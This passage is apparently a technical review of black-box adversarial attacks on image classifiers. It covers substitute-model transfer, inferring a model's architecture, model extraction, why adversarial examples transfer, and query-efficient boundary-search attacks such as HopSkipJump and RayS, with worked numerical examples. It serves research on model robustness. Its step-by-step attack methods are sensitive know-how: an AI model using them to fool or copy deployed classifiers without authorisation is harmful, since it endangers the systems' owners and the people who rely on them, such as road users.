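To find good settings, Papernot and colleagues attacked another MNIST target on their own computer. They tried nine substitute architectures, including an exact match for the target's. At ε = 0.4, the matching substitute had a transfer rate of 75.7%. The five others with convolutional layers ranged from 61.2% to 66.0%, and the three without them from 43.5% to 54.5%. Larger values of ε narrowed these gaps.

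Papernot and colleagues said the substitute's architecture had a limited effect. That seems too optimistic even given their own results, and they varied only the substitute. Juuti and colleagues varied both models, using networks with one to five layers. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer examples transferred than when the substitute had the target's architecture, though two of the drops were tiny. For a three-layer target, the transfer rate fell from 78.4% with a three-layer substitute to about 12% with a one-layer substitute. An attacker doesn't need the target's exact architecture, but a much simpler substitute works poorly.

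The evidence on step size is mixed. In the original experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the transfer rate from 22.4% to 10.8% at ε = 0.25, but only from 85.2% to 82.1% at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues found that larger steps improved transfer on both digits and traffic signs. They stepped toward random classes and tuned the training differently, so the best λ probably depends on the rest of the attack.

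Extra rounds made little difference once the substitute's accuracy levelled off. They raised the transfer rate by 3 to 9 percentage points for ε up to 0.3 and slightly lowered it for larger ε.

The size of ε mattered more than any of these choices. With λ at 0.1, doubling ε from 0.25 to 0.5 almost quadrupled the transfer rate, from 22.4% to 85.2%.

### Would a person notice?

Papernot and colleagues described the altered traffic signs at ε = 0.3 as hard for humans to distinguish from the originals, but did not report testing this with human viewers. A given value of ε also means different things in their two sets of pictures.

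The digits had pixel values from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 77 of the 255 brightness steps. That is roughly ten times the limit of 0.03, or 8 steps, that Yuan and colleagues used for untargeted attacks in 2026. At ε = 0.4, the largest value that Papernot and colleagues recommended, a black background pixel can turn mid-grey. A person could usually still read the digit but would see that something was wrong with the picture.

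For the traffic signs, the researchers subtracted the mean from the pixel values and divided by the standard deviation, so an ε of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the change was at most 0.15 of the full range, or 38 of the 255 brightness steps. If the standard deviation was 0.25, the change was about 19 steps. If the researchers scaled each photograph separately, the change would be even smaller in a dim photograph with little contrast.

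So the changes to the signs were smaller than they seem from the figure of 0.3, but probably still larger than the limit of 8 steps in most photographs. People could presumably still tell what the signs were, but it is much less certain that they would have missed the change.

At values of ε below 0.3, more examples transferred for traffic signs than for digits. Papernot and colleagues suggested that this was because the sign pictures had almost four times as many values to change. But because of the scaling, the same ε meant a smaller change in brightness on the signs, so the two sets of results do not show the effect of picture size alone.

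A large change might also fool the target whatever its direction. Juuti and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a limit of 64/255. Random changes fooled the target 7.5% of the time, the fast gradient sign method 24.4%, and a version that recalculates the gradient over 11 smaller steps 57.4%. The substitute clearly gave useful information about which direction to change the image.

### Inferring the architecture

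Matching the target's architecture helps, so an attacker might try to identify it before training a substitute. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* presents a method for doing this. To test it, the researchers built 11,282 digit classifiers that differed in details such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. Their model had to infer 12 such details from a classifier's answers to 100 pictures.

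| What the attacker sees | Average accuracy over 12 attributes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |
| Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| All probabilities | 73.4% |

Ordinary labels provided very little information about the target, because good classifiers nearly always output the correct digit. The digit they ranked least likely varied much more between classifiers.

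An attacker who sees only labels can do better by designing the query. The researchers adjusted the pixels of a single picture until classifiers with a max-pooling layer, which shrinks the picture inside the network, tended to label it "1" and those without one tended to label it "0". The label a new classifier gave this picture correctly indicated whether it had such a layer 94.8% of the time. With a separate picture for each of the 12 attributes, the average accuracy was 52.7%.

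They also tried to identify which family an ImageNet classifier belonged to, using 19 public models from five families. With 100 queries they were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Adversarial examples made on models from the predicted family then fooled the target in 85.7% of cases. The best approach without that information was to make the examples on several families at once, which fooled the target in 82.2% of cases, 3.5 percentage points fewer.

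### Matching accuracy and matching answers

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates a copy's accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right, from its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. If the target gets 90 of 100 pictures right, a copy that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity, while one that gives the target's answer on every picture, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

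Someone who wants to fool the target cares about the copy's fidelity, especially on altered pictures, while accuracy is the main concern for someone who wants to avoid paying for the target.

A copy can have high fidelity on ordinary pictures even if the attacker has extracted little from the target, because two good classifiers are both usually right and so agree on most pictures. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their best copy, trained on the target's answers to about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, had a fidelity of 96.2% by a measure that considers the top five labels. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, with no queries to the target, had 95.1%.

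Jagielski and colleagues also found a practical limit on fidelity. Random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures, affect where a network's boundaries end up. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, they gave the attacker the target's exact training set and training method. The copies matched 93.4% of the target's answers on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Using the same random choices as the target raised the figure for adversarial examples to only 73.6%. Recovering the weights directly, as with Ito and colleagues' tiny networks, avoids this problem where feasible.

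Trained copies therefore match the target least well on the altered pictures that matter most to an attacker. An untargeted attack can still succeed because any wrong label from the target is enough, but a targeted attack needs both models to give the wrong label the attacker chose. In Moshruba and Parsa's run of the 2016 method on MNIST, 52.7% of untargeted examples changed the target's label, but only 11.4% of targeted ones produced the wanted label.

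### Copies made with little or no real data

Moshruba and Parsa also tried the 2016 method on harder images, each time with 100 seeds and 102,400 queries. The copy's agreement with the target fell from 96.1% on MNIST to 77.5% on clothing and 24.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%. Untargeted examples made on the CIFAR-10 copy with ε = 64/255 still changed the target's label 43.7% of the time, while targeted ones succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

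More real pictures would probably have helped more than extra queries. Jagielski and colleagues reached 88.8% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries. Their attacker had all 50,000 training pictures without labels and used a method that learns from both labeled and unlabeled pictures. The gap between the two results is very large, but the targets and training methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures.

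*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's, and ranks attacks with no real data as the hardest. Earlier attacks without real data trained a new network to generate the query images. That network starts out producing noise, so it can waste thousands of queries before its images become informative.

Recent attacks start from a pretrained image generator instead. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker uses text prompts to produce pictures with the public generator Stable Diffusion. The target labels each picture once, and the attacker then trains the substitute on the labeled pictures. The attacker needs no real pictures because the generator's developers already trained it on a vast number of them.

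*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the images that Stable Diffusion can generate for ones on which the target's prediction is uncertain, then makes many slight variations of each. The paper compares this method with Knockoff Nets, an older method that queries the target with real images from a different dataset. The comparison measures the copy's agreement with the target on GTSRB when the attacker sees only labels.

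| Queries | Generated pictures (Thesia and Suthar) | Real pictures from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55.4% | 42.1% |
| 10,000 | 86.3% | 75.4% |
| 100,000 | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The generator helped most when queries were scarce, and its advantage had disappeared by 100,000 queries. The label-only figures need some caution because the search measures the target's uncertainty by how evenly its scores are spread, which a single label doesn't show. These figures also measure agreement on ordinary pictures. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, the copy with the highest agreement was the least useful for targeted attacks, so an attacker can't infer from 96% agreement how many adversarial examples would transfer.

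## Experiments on transfer between models

Models trained by different people for the same task often misclassify the same altered pictures. An attacker may therefore be able to train a substitute on similar pictures, find examples that fool it, and use them against the target model without querying the target first. How well this works depends on the two models and on how the attacker makes the examples.

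### Across different kinds of classifier

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether adversarial examples made for one MNIST digit classifier also fooled others. They used neural networks and four other kinds of classifier. Logistic regression turns weighted sums of pixel values into probabilities. A linear support vector machine places a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest training pictures. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to single pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar training pictures and copies their label.

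The first experiments tested transfer within each technique, using five models trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The other three techniques were more resistant.

The researchers then trained one model of each of the five kinds on the same 50,000 digits. The support vector machine misclassified 91.4% of the adversarial examples made to fool the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.4%. The decision tree was the easiest target, misclassifying 47.2% to 89.3% of examples depending on which model they were made to fool. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying 0.8% to 38.3%. A majority vote of all five models misclassified 44.1% of the logistic regression examples.

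The source models are not strictly comparable, because the attack on the decision tree changed pictures only about a tenth as much as the attacks on the other models. The ranges also seem to include examples tested on the same model they were made on. If so, even a direct attack fooled the neural network at most 38.3% of the time, and the network's resistance to transfer is partly due to the attack being weak.

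### Gradients that point the same way

If two models' gradients have the same signs for a picture, the fast gradient sign method makes exactly the same change on both.

An appendix to the 2016 paper that introduced the substitute attack reports a test of whether the substitute's gradients agree in sign with the target's. For each pixel, the researchers counted how often both gradients were positive and compared this with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Their measure of the difference ranged from 61,403 to 88,813 for the substitutes, but was only 596 for random signs. Agreement was highest near the centre of the image, where the digit is.

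The gradients were clearly related, but the score did not predict how well the examples transferred. The substitute with the target's own architecture had the lowest score, even though its examples had transferred best.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a better measure. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's cost, which they call the loss, and let *ĝ* be the substitute's gradient. An attacker limited to an L2 change of ε moves the picture by ε along *ĝ*. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the target's loss rises by

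ε (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖ = ε ‖*g*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access, the attacker would move along *g* itself and raise the loss by ε‖*g*‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. A white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. An attack using a substitute's gradient of (4, 3) raises it by 0.48, while a substitute gradient of (4, −3) leaves it unchanged. If the cosine between the target's and substitute's gradients were 0.2, the loss would rise by a fifth as much as in the white-box attack. The attacker could offset this with a change five times as large, as long as the loss stays roughly linear.

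The formula also shows that a target with larger gradients is easier to fool, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, how much the substitute's loss varies with the particular pictures in its training set. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find a weak spot that exists only in the substitute.

One set of experiments used classifiers that tell 8s from 9s. The target and the substitute each had 5,900 training pictures, with none in common, and the attacker sent no queries. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, transfer attacks came closer to the white-box result. Simpler substitutes, mostly ones whose training had penalized large weights, transferred better on average, and they did about as well with a fifth of the training pictures as with all of them. Juuti and colleagues' one-layer substitutes did badly against a three-layer target,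 but those were simpler in a different way, because they had fewer layers.

### Boundaries in similar places

Gradients describe how a model's output changes near the original picture. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied how far the decision boundaries are from the original picture and how many different changes cross them.

If a change to an image needs only a fraction α of the effect of the best possible change, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work. When a fifth of the effect is enough, there are up to 25. On one fully connected MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, and about 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On a convolutional network, they found about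 15 directions, and only 2 of them transferred to a second convolutional network.

They also measured the distance from digits to the boundaries. In the direction of an attack, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 away, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63 when the second network had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. An attack with an L2 distance of 5 easily covers both distances, but it is a large change, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 46 of the 255 brightness steps.

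On a simple task, an attacker may not need a substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers that distinguished 3s from 7s by shifting each digit an L2 distance of 4 toward the average of the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

Researchers also built a case where transfer fails. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A linear model cannot use this clue because neither pixel alone indicates the class, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product. Before the researchers altered the pixels, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model could still be fooled, but by changes that had no effect on the other. Two vulnerable models therefore may not share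 a weakness if they rely on different clues.

### Clues that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary models share weaknesses because they learn the same faint clues from their training pictures. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. They call a useful feature non-robust if it fails this test.

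To find out whether non-robust features really help with classification, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly so that an ordinary model labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the picture with the label "cat".
4. Repeat for the whole training set, then train a new model on the result.

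A person learning from these pictures would learn nothing useful about cats. But the new model classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also found that architectures that learned better from such a training set were more easily fooled by examples transferred from another network, as the theory predicts.

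The changes may also have carried some ordinary, visible clues, called robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that these features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They cannot explain the result of a second version of the experiment, in which every dog gets the same wrong label. There the visible clues point to the wrong class, so learning them would lower accuracy on real pictures.

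The theory does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that exploit flaws in a single model and do not transfer to others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls these "adversarial bugs". An attacker without access to the target model therefore needs examples based on features that the models share.

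A newer proposal traces adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has perpendicular directions for. For example, a layer with two neurons cannot give three concepts perpendicular directions. If it spaces them evenly, at 120 degrees, strengthening one concept by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing superposition in toy models changed their robustness, but it had no method for controlling superposition in a real model.

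These explanations are mostly compatible, because models that learn the same subtle patterns should have similar gradients and decision boundaries. The experimental results differ mainly on how many adversarial examples come from the data and how many from quirks of training.

### Making examples that transfer

An attacker can do much better than the methods of 2016 allowed. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than a hundred attacks, most of them using the same substitute model, the convolutional network ResNet-50. The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and let each pixel value change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

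Repeating the gradient calculation over ten small steps fools the substitute almost every time, but it transfers worse than a single large step, because the changes become too specific to that model. One remedy is momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = *μg*ₜ + ∇ₜ / ‖∇ₜ‖₁

Here ∇ₜ is the gradient at step *t*, *μ* sets how much of the old direction remains, and the attacker moves each pixel according to the sign of *g*ₜ₊₁.

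Random transformations help more. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts or rearranges the picture before calculating the gradient, often averaging the gradients from several versions. Changes that affect the substitute model only when a few pixels are in exact positions then tend to cancel out.

An attacker can apply the same idea to models by making one example that fools an ensemble of substitutes at once. The example then depends less on the quirks of any one substitute.

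The table gives average success rates for untargeted attacks. Vision transformers are networks that split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
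| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Momentum, shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0% | 94.4% | 77.1% |
| OPS (many random transformations and small changes) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Momentum, ensemble of all four convolutional networks | 99.4% | Part of the ensemble | 54.4% |

The attack success rate against transformers rose from 22.8% with one substitute to 54.4% with four. Shuffling and rotating blocks of the image achieved 77.1% with only one substitute. The four substitutes were all convolutional, so they may have shared weaknesses that transformers lack.

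For the best attacks, success rates on convolutional networks and vision transformers now differ little, whichever family the substitute comes from. With a vision transformer as the substitute, LL2S, the most successful method in the benchmark, fooled the four convolutional networks 84.3% of the time and three other transformers 85.8% of the time.

Results within a model family still differ by task. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reported transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

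### Why targeted attacks transfer worse

A targeted attack transfers only if both models give the same wrong label, so it can fail even where their decision boundaries nearly coincide. If an attacker changes an image of a stop sign until the substitute model classifies it as a yield sign, the same change may push the image across the target model's boundary into the "no entry" class instead.

In the benchmark, the untargeted version of the block-shuffling attack fooled the three other convolutional networks 94.4% of the time, while the targeted version fooled them only 22.7% of the time. Against transformers, the rates were 77.1% and 30.1%. The targeted version did worse even though it ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

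The drop in success rate depends heavily on the method. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, had a success rate that fell only from 93.3% to 82.8% on the convolutional networks and from 79.6% to 73.7% on the transformers. Low targeted transfer is therefore partly due to the limits of particular attacks.

Most targeted attacks also need a substitute whose classes include the one the attacker wants the target to predict. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* considers an attacker whose substitute has none of the target's classes. The attacker sends the target images from the substitute's classes and records the labels it returns. If the target often gives the wanted label to images from one of these classes, the attacker can use the substitute to craft examples aimed at that class instead.

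### Adversarially trained models

The benchmark counts every picture the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack, so its success rates against an adversarially trained model can mislead. Ten plain steps on ResNet-50 scored 39.7%, more than three times the average against ordinary transformers. But most untargeted attacks, weak or strong, scored between 38% and 50%, so about 38 percentage points of each score are probably mostly the model's ordinary errors.

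The targeted results support this reading, since ordinary errors rarely produce the class an attacker chose. Nearly every targeted attack succeeded 0.3% of the time or less. The exception was OPS, which succeeded 45.2% of the time, more often than in its targeted attacks on the ordinary convolutional networks.

Strong untargeted attacks did have an effect. OPS scored 60.9%, and DRA, which first fine-tunes the substitute, scored 70.8%. If the model misclassifies about 39% of unaltered pictures, OPS fooled it on roughly a third of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly.

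Adversarial training also makes a model a better substitute. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on their adversarially trained network transferred about twice as often as those made on the ordinary one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern across many pairs of newer models. A likely reason is that an adversarially trained model relies less on features peculiar to it, so the attacker has to change features that other models also use.

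Tests that use only ordinary substitutes can therefore make transfer attacks look weaker than they are. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimated the difference by comparing an attacker who could choose a defended substitute with one who could not. Having that option raised the expected accuracy loss from about 4.6 to 17.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from about 3.7 to 7.9 on ImageNet.

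### How the test affects the rate

Other choices make transfer look easier than it is. Suppose a target misreads 200 of 1,000 pictures before an attack and 400 afterwards, including the original 200. A simple count gives a success rate of 40%, but the attack fooled the target on only 200 of the 800 pictures it had read correctly, or 25%. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by leaving out pictures that either model misread at the start. They also left out examples that failed to fool the substitute, which usually raises the rate. This suits a study of transfer, but it overstates an attacker's chance of success with a randomly chosen picture.

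An average success rate can also include models the attacker already had. The benchmark lists an average of 66.8% for its basic ensemble attack, but four of the 13 models in that average were the attacker's own substitutes. Without those four, the average is 52.2%.

The limit of 16 brightness steps is twice what Yuan and colleagues used for untargeted attacks, and larger changes fool more models for reasons that have little to do with the substitute model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) used stricter tests, with targeted attacks, limits as low as 4 steps, and only images that every model had classified correctly. Some studies also test examples that exist only as high-precision numbers. Saving these as ordinary image files rounds the values and can weaken the attack, so the benchmark's researchers recommend saving the examples before testing them.

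Shared training data is harder to correct for. The models in an ImageNet benchmark have all learned the same classes, usually from the same pictures. Demontis and colleagues kept the two training sets separate, but still drew both from one collection of digits. If transfer depends on faint clues in the data, a substitute trained on pictures from elsewhere should share fewer of those clues with the target. Such a substitute may be the best a real attacker has. Research on deepfake detectors, which classify pictures as real or generated, also suggests that shared data matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) linked transfer of one attack to shared pretraining and training data, and transfer of another mainly to having the same underlying network.

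*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also shows how much success depends on the choice of substitute. With a single substitute, the better of the two attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time on average. When a picture counted as a success if an example from any of the available substitutes worked, the average was 90.0%. But an attacker can only find out which example works by querying the target.

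## Experiments that search the target's decision boundary

An attacker who can query the target may not need a substitute model. A boundary search starts with a picture that the target gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and uses the target's labels to bring it closer to the original. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't rely on examples transferring from another model, but has to run a new search for every picture.

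### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues developed the first method of this kind that worked on full-size photographs, the Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from random pixels that the target puts in some other class than the original. A targeted attack starts from any picture of the wanted class. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Shift the picture in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
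2. Move it a little way straight toward the original.
3. Query the target. If the label is still wrong, keep the new picture. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The length of the random shift depends on how curved the boundary is. If the boundary is nearly flat over that length, about half of the shifts should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the shift. The step toward the original also shrinks as the picture gets closer, and the attack ends when this step is almost zero.

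The final changes were about as small as those from white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two white-box methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ means a typical change of 0.0003. That is less than a tenth of one brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would remove most of the change through rounding.

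This precision took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture, which would cost about $2,900 at the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018. An attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started with a picture of a Dalmatian and, after about 10,000 queries, had altered it so that it clearly looked like a tiger cat to a person, while the model still labeled it "Dalmatian".

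The result also depends partly on chance. Ten runs on the same photograph ended at two different adversarial examples, which were similar distances from the original.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack throws away every shift that restores the correct label, although these labels also contain information about where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of label to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round of their attack has four steps:

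1. Use binary search between the current picture and the original to find a picture *x* just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query *B* copies of *x*, each shifted a tiny distance in a random direction, and estimate the normal from the labels.
3. Move *x* along the normal, further into the wrong class. In round *t*, first try a step equal to the distance from the original divided by √*t*. If that restores the correct label, halve the step until it doesn't.
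4. Use binary search to return to the boundary, along the line toward the original.

The estimate of the normal is

*v* = (1/(*B* − 1)) × Σ (*φ*ᵦ − *φ̄*) *u*ᵦ

Here *u*ᵦ is the random direction of copy *b*, *φ*ᵦ is +1 if the target gets that copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right, and *φ̄* is the average of the *φ*ᵦ values. A binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, so more of the copies tend to fall on one side, and subtracting *φ̄* corrects for this.

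The two-pixel target from the theory section, which returns "positive" when 3*a* + 4*b* > 2.5, is enough for a full round. The original is (0.2, 0.2), which is negative, and the attacker starts from the positive picture (1, 0.2). Binary search finds the boundary at (0.567, 0.2), a distance of 0.367 from the original. The attacker then tries four small shifts:

| Direction of shift | Label | Contribution to the sum |
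|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | positive | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | positive | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −1) | negative | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | negative | (1, 0) |

Two labels are positive and two are negative, so *φ̄* is 0. The contributions add up to (1.2, 2.4), and dividing by 3 gives *v* = (0.4, 0.8). The true normal points along (3, 4), so the estimate is about 10 degrees off.

In the first round, the attacker takes a step of 0.367, equal to its current distance from the original, and reaches (0.731, 0.528). A binary search back toward the original ends at (0.401, 0.324), which reduces the distance from 0.367 to 0.236. The smallest possible distance is 0.22.

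The estimate is much worse on a full-size picture. The attack uses 100 shifted copies in the first round and 100√*t* in round *t*, but 100 directions capture only about 0.04% of the squared length of the true gradient, according to the formula that Xu and colleagues gave for a similar estimate. The attack therefore needs many rounds, and each round takes many queries. With the settings in the paper, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 5,000 for about 16.

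Even so, the method was far more efficient than the random walk. The table shows the median L2 distance between the adversarial image and the original for 100 photographs, tested on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
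| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30 equals changing every pixel value by about 1.5 brightness steps, and a distance of 31.95 equals changing each by about 21 steps. After 5,000 queries, most untargeted examples from HopSkipJumpAttack would therefore look unchanged, while most from the Boundary Attack would still be visibly noisy.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also proved that, if the attacker knows the true normal, the search converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary can have several such points, so the search may end at one that is not the nearest to the original.

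### Searching over directions

A second family of attacks searches over directions, which researchers call rays, starting from the original picture. For each direction *d*, let *g*(*d*) be the distance from the picture at which the label first changes. The goal is to find the direction with the smallest *g*(*d*).

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this formulation in an attack known as OPT. Unlike the label, the distance *g*(*d*) usually varies smoothly with direction, so the attacker can estimate its slope and adjust the direction to reduce the distance. The method also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as ensembles of decision trees. But estimating each slope requires many values of *g*, each found by binary search.

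*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduced the number of queries by checking only whether a small tilt of the ray brings the boundary closer. In the two-pixel example, the ray (1, 0) reaches the boundary after 0.367. Tilting it to (0.995, 0.1) and travelling the same distance leads to (0.565, 0.237). The weighted sum there is 2.64, above the threshold of 2.5, so the label is "positive" and the boundary must be closer along the new ray. This check takes one query instead of about ten. The attacker typically tests 200 random tilts, adds up those that bring the boundary closer and subtracts the others. The attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods.

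Both attacks minimize L2 distance. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) instead works with an L-infinity limit and does not estimate slopes. White-box attacks with such a limit usually change nearly every value by the full amount allowed, so *RayS* considers only rays on which every value goes up or down by the same amount. The attacker starts with every value going up, then reverses the direction for the entire picture, then for each half, then for each quarter, and so on.

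Suppose a picture has four values, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, all 0.5, and the target changes its label when 4*a* + 3*b* − *c* − 2*d* > 3. The sum is now 2.

- With all four values going up, the sum rises by 4 for each unit of change, so the label changes at 0.25.
- Reversing all four makes the sum fall. The attacker tests this ray with one query at 0.25, finds that the label hasn't changed, and drops it.
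- Reversing only the first two also fails after one query.
- Reversing only the last two works at 0.25. A binary search along this ray then finds that the label already changes at 0.1.

Reversing any single value from there gives a worse ray, which the attacker can detect each time with one query at 0.1. The attacker has found the best ray, (up, up, down, down), using a binary search on only two of the eight rays tested. RayS saves most of its queries by rejecting bad rays this quickly.

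In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries each, RayS fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.8%. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and OPT on 14.2%, though neither was designed for an L-infinity limit. RayS is deterministic and has no step sizes to tune. Given enough queries, it reaches a ray that no single reversal can improve, but reversing several values at once might give a better one.

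### Newer ways to save queries

RayS still runs a binary search, which takes about ten queries, whenever a ray passes the quick test. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, pointed out that the attacker only needs to know which of two rays is better, not exactly where each crosses the boundary. Suppose the best ray so far crosses at 0.25 and two new candidates would cross at 0.12 and 0.18. At a distance of 0.25, both candidates change the label. At 0.125, only the first does, so after four queries the attacker keeps it and records 0.125 as its distance.

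The expected number of queries per round is also four if the attacker tests at the median crossing distance, where each ray has a 50% chance of having already crossed. If the two rays are independent, exactly one has crossed half of the time, so the attacker needs two attempts on average, with two queries each. In tests on six ImageNet models, the version that used the median needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round. On ResNet-50, it averaged 686 queries per successful attack, compared with 1,244 for RayS.

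*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) returned to using the boundary's normal. The attack mixes the current direction with the normal and increases the normal's share until the mixture crosses the boundary at the same distance as the current direction did. A direction between these two reaches the boundary at a shorter distance. In the experiments, two-thirds of that share was usually close to the best choice, though there is no proof of this. The attack also tries to detect when it is stuck at a local optimum and to escape.

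ARS-OPT, an attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to ray search. It uses its recent steps to predict where the ray is heading and estimates the gradient there. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses the gradient of a substitute model. Both search for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier. The researchers report that their approach was more query-efficient than 13 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

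Liu and colleagues focused on the start of the search. RayS begins by brightening every pixel, regardless of the picture. Their attack instead divides the picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much each pattern varies from block to block, creates random noise with the same variation, and raises or lowers each pixel value according to the sign of the noise. These steps require no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along the resulting ray was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting ray and 0.533 for RayS's.

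The second part of the attack groups neighboring pixel values that already move in the same direction and reverses the direction of each group, to avoid breaking up patterns that work. A 224-by-224 picture then has 6,000 to 20,000 groups to reverse instead of 150,528 separate values.

The benefit is greatest when queries are scarce. Within 50 queries, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of pictures and ADBA on 22.5%. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%, and within 5,000 both attacks succeeded every time. Another version reached 37.0% with ten queries, but it used the block size that had done best in the tests, which an attacker would first have to find.

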